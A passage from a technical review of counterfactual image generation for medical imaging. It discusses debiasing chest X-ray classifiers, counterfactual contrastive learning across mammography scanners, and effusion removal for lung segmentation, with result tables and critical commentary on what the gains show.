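Xing and colleagues then added X-rays with the opposite view to the biased training data, keeping each patient's effusion label. They compared this with two common remedies: duplicating X-rays with rare combinations of view and effusion, and making random changes such as crops and rotations. Each remedy doubled the size of the training set. The table shows how many predictions changed when the researchers switched the view of the test X-rays, and the AUC on real X-rays at the strongest bias.

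| Training data | Predictions changed, weakest bias | Middle | Strongest | AUC on real X-rays, strongest bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% | 0.703 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 0.734 |
| Random image changes | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% | 0.714 |
| Counterfactual views added | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 0.712 |

At the strongest bias, the untreated classifier changed 59.3% of its predictions here, compared with 47% in the audit. The figures come from separate experiments, and Xing and colleagues do not explain the gap. It may be chance, since the 59.3% is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of 19.7 points. At the weakest bias, the classifier changed fewer predictions here (7.0%) than in the audit (11%). Counterfactual training would look highly effective against either figure for the strongest bias.

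The results on real X-rays are less impressive. Counterfactual training raised the AUC only from 0.703 to 0.712, well within the variation between runs, while duplicating rare combinations raised it to 0.734. Both fall far short of the 0.841 that the classifier reached with the weakest bias and no correction. A shortage of effusions does not explain the gap, because the most biased training set contained slightly more of them (695) than the least biased one (648).

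One possible explanation is that the classifier learned to tell real X-rays from generated ones. In the most biased training set, real back-to-front X-rays usually showed an effusion, while generated ones usually did not, because every view had been reversed. The classifier could have learned both rules and applied one to real images and the other to generated ones. In the audit, it would then label both a real front-to-back X-ray and its generated back-to-front version as healthy, so its prediction would not change even though it relied on the view in both.

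Xing and colleagues report in their appendix that they used different versions of RadCF to make the training and audit images, so that the classifier could not pass the audit by fitting one generator's edits. This makes the two-rule explanation less likely, but does not rule it out if both versions leave similar traces. Testing on real X-rays with equal effusion rates in both views would be more convincing.

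### Altered scans or new ones?

Ibrahim and colleagues introduced a different shortcut by linking effusion to sex in the training data, and tested their classifiers on unbiased real X-rays. At a bias level of 0.9, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. The researchers also varied the share of labeled X-rays from 100% down to 1%. They trained generators on the same biased data and added one synthetic X-ray for each real one, so that the synthetic set had the opposite bias.

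The synthetic X-rays were either counterfactuals of real patients or new samples not based on any particular patient. The researchers made both kinds under each of the three rules for the other attributes: deterministic (keep them fixed), undirected (redraw them from the data) and causal (follow the causal graph). The table gives average AUCs as percentages. The first two rows cover all 21 combinations of bias and labelling, and the other rows cover the four bias levels from 0.5 to 0.95.

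| Labels | Synthetic X-rays | None added | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All settings | Counterfactuals | 78.9 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| All settings | New samples | 78.9 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| 100% | Counterfactuals | 86.2 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| 100% | New samples | 86.2 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| 1% | Counterfactuals | 75.4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| 1% | New samples | 75.4 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

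New samples did better than counterfactuals on average, mainly because they helped more when labels were scarce. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to the new samples' greater variety, since each counterfactual alters an existing labelled X-ray and a few labelled patients give only a narrow range of images. When every X-ray had a label, counterfactuals did slightly better under the undirected and causal rules, perhaps because starting from a real image makes them more realistic.

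Knowing the direction of the causal arrows hardly affected these averages, since the causal rule beat the undirected one by less than 0.2 points for both kinds of image. Most of the advantage over the deterministic rule therefore came from knowing which variables were related. That advantage was largest when labels were scarce.

The direction mattered more for fairness between age groups. The researchers trained classifiers on CheXpert with 10% of the labels, tested them on MIMIC-CXR, and measured the difference in AUC between the age groups for which the classifier worked best and worst. Without synthetic X-rays, the gap was 0.087. Counterfactuals reduced it to 0.062 under the deterministic rule, 0.067 under the causal rule and 0.077 under the undirected rule. New samples reduced it to 0.055, 0.052 and 0.070, respectively. The undirected rule changes age along with effusion, so its X-rays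 strengthen the link between effusion and age, although they weaken the one between effusion and sex.

No method helped when the bias was complete. If every woman in the training data has an effusion and no man does, nothing in the data shows how a healthy woman's X-ray differs from that of a woman with an effusion. The AUC was 50.3 without synthetic X-rays and at most 52.7 with them, which is close to chance. A generator can rebalance combinations that occur in its training data, but can only extrapolate to combinations that are absent.

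### Pairing a scan with its counterfactual on another scanner

New samples cannot replace counterfactuals in training methods that need two versions of the same patient's scan, such as contrastive learning. This method trains a network, without disease labels, to produce similar lists of features for two versions of one image and dissimilar lists for different images. The two versions usually differ by random crops and colour changes. Roschewitz and colleagues instead pair each real scan with a counterfactual that shows it as if it came from another scanner, then apply the usual random changes to both.

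Let zᵢ and zⱼ be the features of the two versions, sim a measure of their similarity, and τ a constant. The loss for the pair is

L = −log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ)],

where the sum covers every other image in the batch, including j. With τ = 0.5, a similarity of 0.8 within the pair and one unrelated image at 0.2, the loss is 0.26. If the unrelated image is also at 0.8, perhaps because it came from the same scanner, the loss rises to 0.69. The network can lower the loss by ignoring the scanner.

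The causal graph for mammograms contains only the scanner and the image. Everything about the patient goes into the noise, so the generator doesn't need disease labels. This works only if patients scanned on different machines are otherwise similar. If one scanner mostly served older women, the generator could learn to treat signs of age as part of that scanner's style.

The fuller study, *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, compares this paired method with a control that uses the same real and generated images but treats them all as unrelated. The researchers then tried to identify the scanner from each trained network's features, and were right 85% of the time with ordinary contrastive learning, 87% with the control and 68% with the paired method. Adding generated images therefore made the scanner harder to identify only when they were paired with the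 real ones.

The features also worked better for diagnosis, especially on rarer scanners and with few labels. With about 2,200 labelled mammograms, a simple breast density classifier built on the features gained between 0.7 and 3 AUC points on three of the rarer scanners. On mammograms from Vietnam that were not used to train the generator, the gain was 4 to 6 points with 560 to 1,121 labels. With tens of thousands of labels, the differences mostly disappeared.

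The same approach can reduce differences in classifier performance between groups of patients. When the researchers paired X-rays with counterfactuals of the opposite sex, pneumonia detection in women improved by 2 AUC points on PadChest with 3,249 labels and by 5 points on CheXpert with 1,381 labels. On a third dataset, the gap between men and women narrowed partly because results for men got slightly worse.

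### Removing an effusion to outline the lungs

Counterfactual scans can also help analyse a patient's own scan, without any retraining. An effusion hides part of the lung, so programs that outline the lungs often leave that part out. *CF-Seg* (Mehta, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses a hierarchical autoencoder to remove the effusion, then gives the resulting X-ray to an ordinary segmentation network. The network had learned from automatic outlines in a public database, many of which also left out the hidden part of the lung.

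Two doctors, each reviewing one X-ray collection, compared the new outlines with the database's without knowing which was which. On X-rays with an effusion, they preferred the new outlines in 74% of cases for MIMIC-CXR and 72% for PadChest. On healthy X-rays, they preferred the new outlines in only 45% and 43% of cases, so the method did not help when there was no disease to remove.

The database outlines came from a different program, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the counterfactual. A second test isolates it by using the same segmentation network with and without the counterfactual step. The doctors outlined the lungs by hand on 50 X-rays with effusions from each collection. Mehta and colleagues measured the overlap between these outlines and the network's with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. With the counterfactual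 step, the score for the right lung rose from 89.2% to 90.6% on MIMIC-CXR and from 89.5% to 90.6% on PadChest. It rose more, by 2.7 and 4.1 points, on X-rays where the database had made the lungs too small. The score for the left lung hardly changed.

For a larger test without hand-drawn outlines, Mehta and colleagues assumed that lungs are about the same size in patients with and without an effusion. Their method reduced the difference in average right-lung size from 893 to 398 on MIMIC-CXR and from 1,189 to 306 on PadChest, in the study's units. But fluid compresses the lung, as Ibrahim and colleagues assume in their causal graph, so some of that difference may be real.

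An image can be useful here without being a correct counterfactual. Mehta and colleagues want to remove the fluid and leave the anatomy unchanged, so that the outline fits the patient's actual lung. If the patient had never had the effusion, the lung might have been larger, and an image that correctly showed the larger lung could give a worse outline of the actual one.

### Do better classifiers show that the counterfactuals are right?

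If a classifier diagnoses better after training on generated scans, that is only weak evidence that the scans are correct counterfactuals. Cooke and colleagues also trained a classifier on real X-rays and their edited versions. Its AUC rose by 3% to 19% on NIH and MIMIC-CXR data, and by 1% to 11% for five of six diseases in external tests. But their editor has no causal graph, and the image generator it uses was also trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the edited X-rays may have helped by adding information from a second hospital.

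Training on the edited X-rays also introduced a new error. Each image had only one added disease, so the classifier learned to underestimate other diseases whenever one was present. Each edit can therefore be right for its patient while the images as a set misrepresent how often diseases occur together.

Ibrahim and colleagues' new samples are stronger evidence that training gains do not require correct counterfactuals. These samples do not depict real patients, so they cannot be checked against how a particular person would have looked, but on average they helped more than counterfactuals did. For training, it is enough that the synthetic X-rays show the right range of healthy and diseased people. Model B in the rotation example would do this as well as model A, even though it gives each patient a different healthy scan than model A does.

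Contrastive learning is more demanding because it teaches the network to ignore whatever differs between a scan and its counterfactual. If changing the scanner also changed breast density, the network would learn to ignore density and should become worse at measuring it. The improvement in density classification is therefore some evidence that the generator preserved density. It provides little evidence about features the task did not need, such as the exact position of a blood vessel.

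Even here, the generator did not have to be very good. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* compares three versions of it. A scanner classifier assigned their mammograms to the intended scanner 49%, 77% and 96% of the time. Training with the weakest version still worked at least as well as ordinary contrastive learning. The best version raised AUC by 0.5 to 4 points over the middle one on the rarest scanner, but made little difference on some others.
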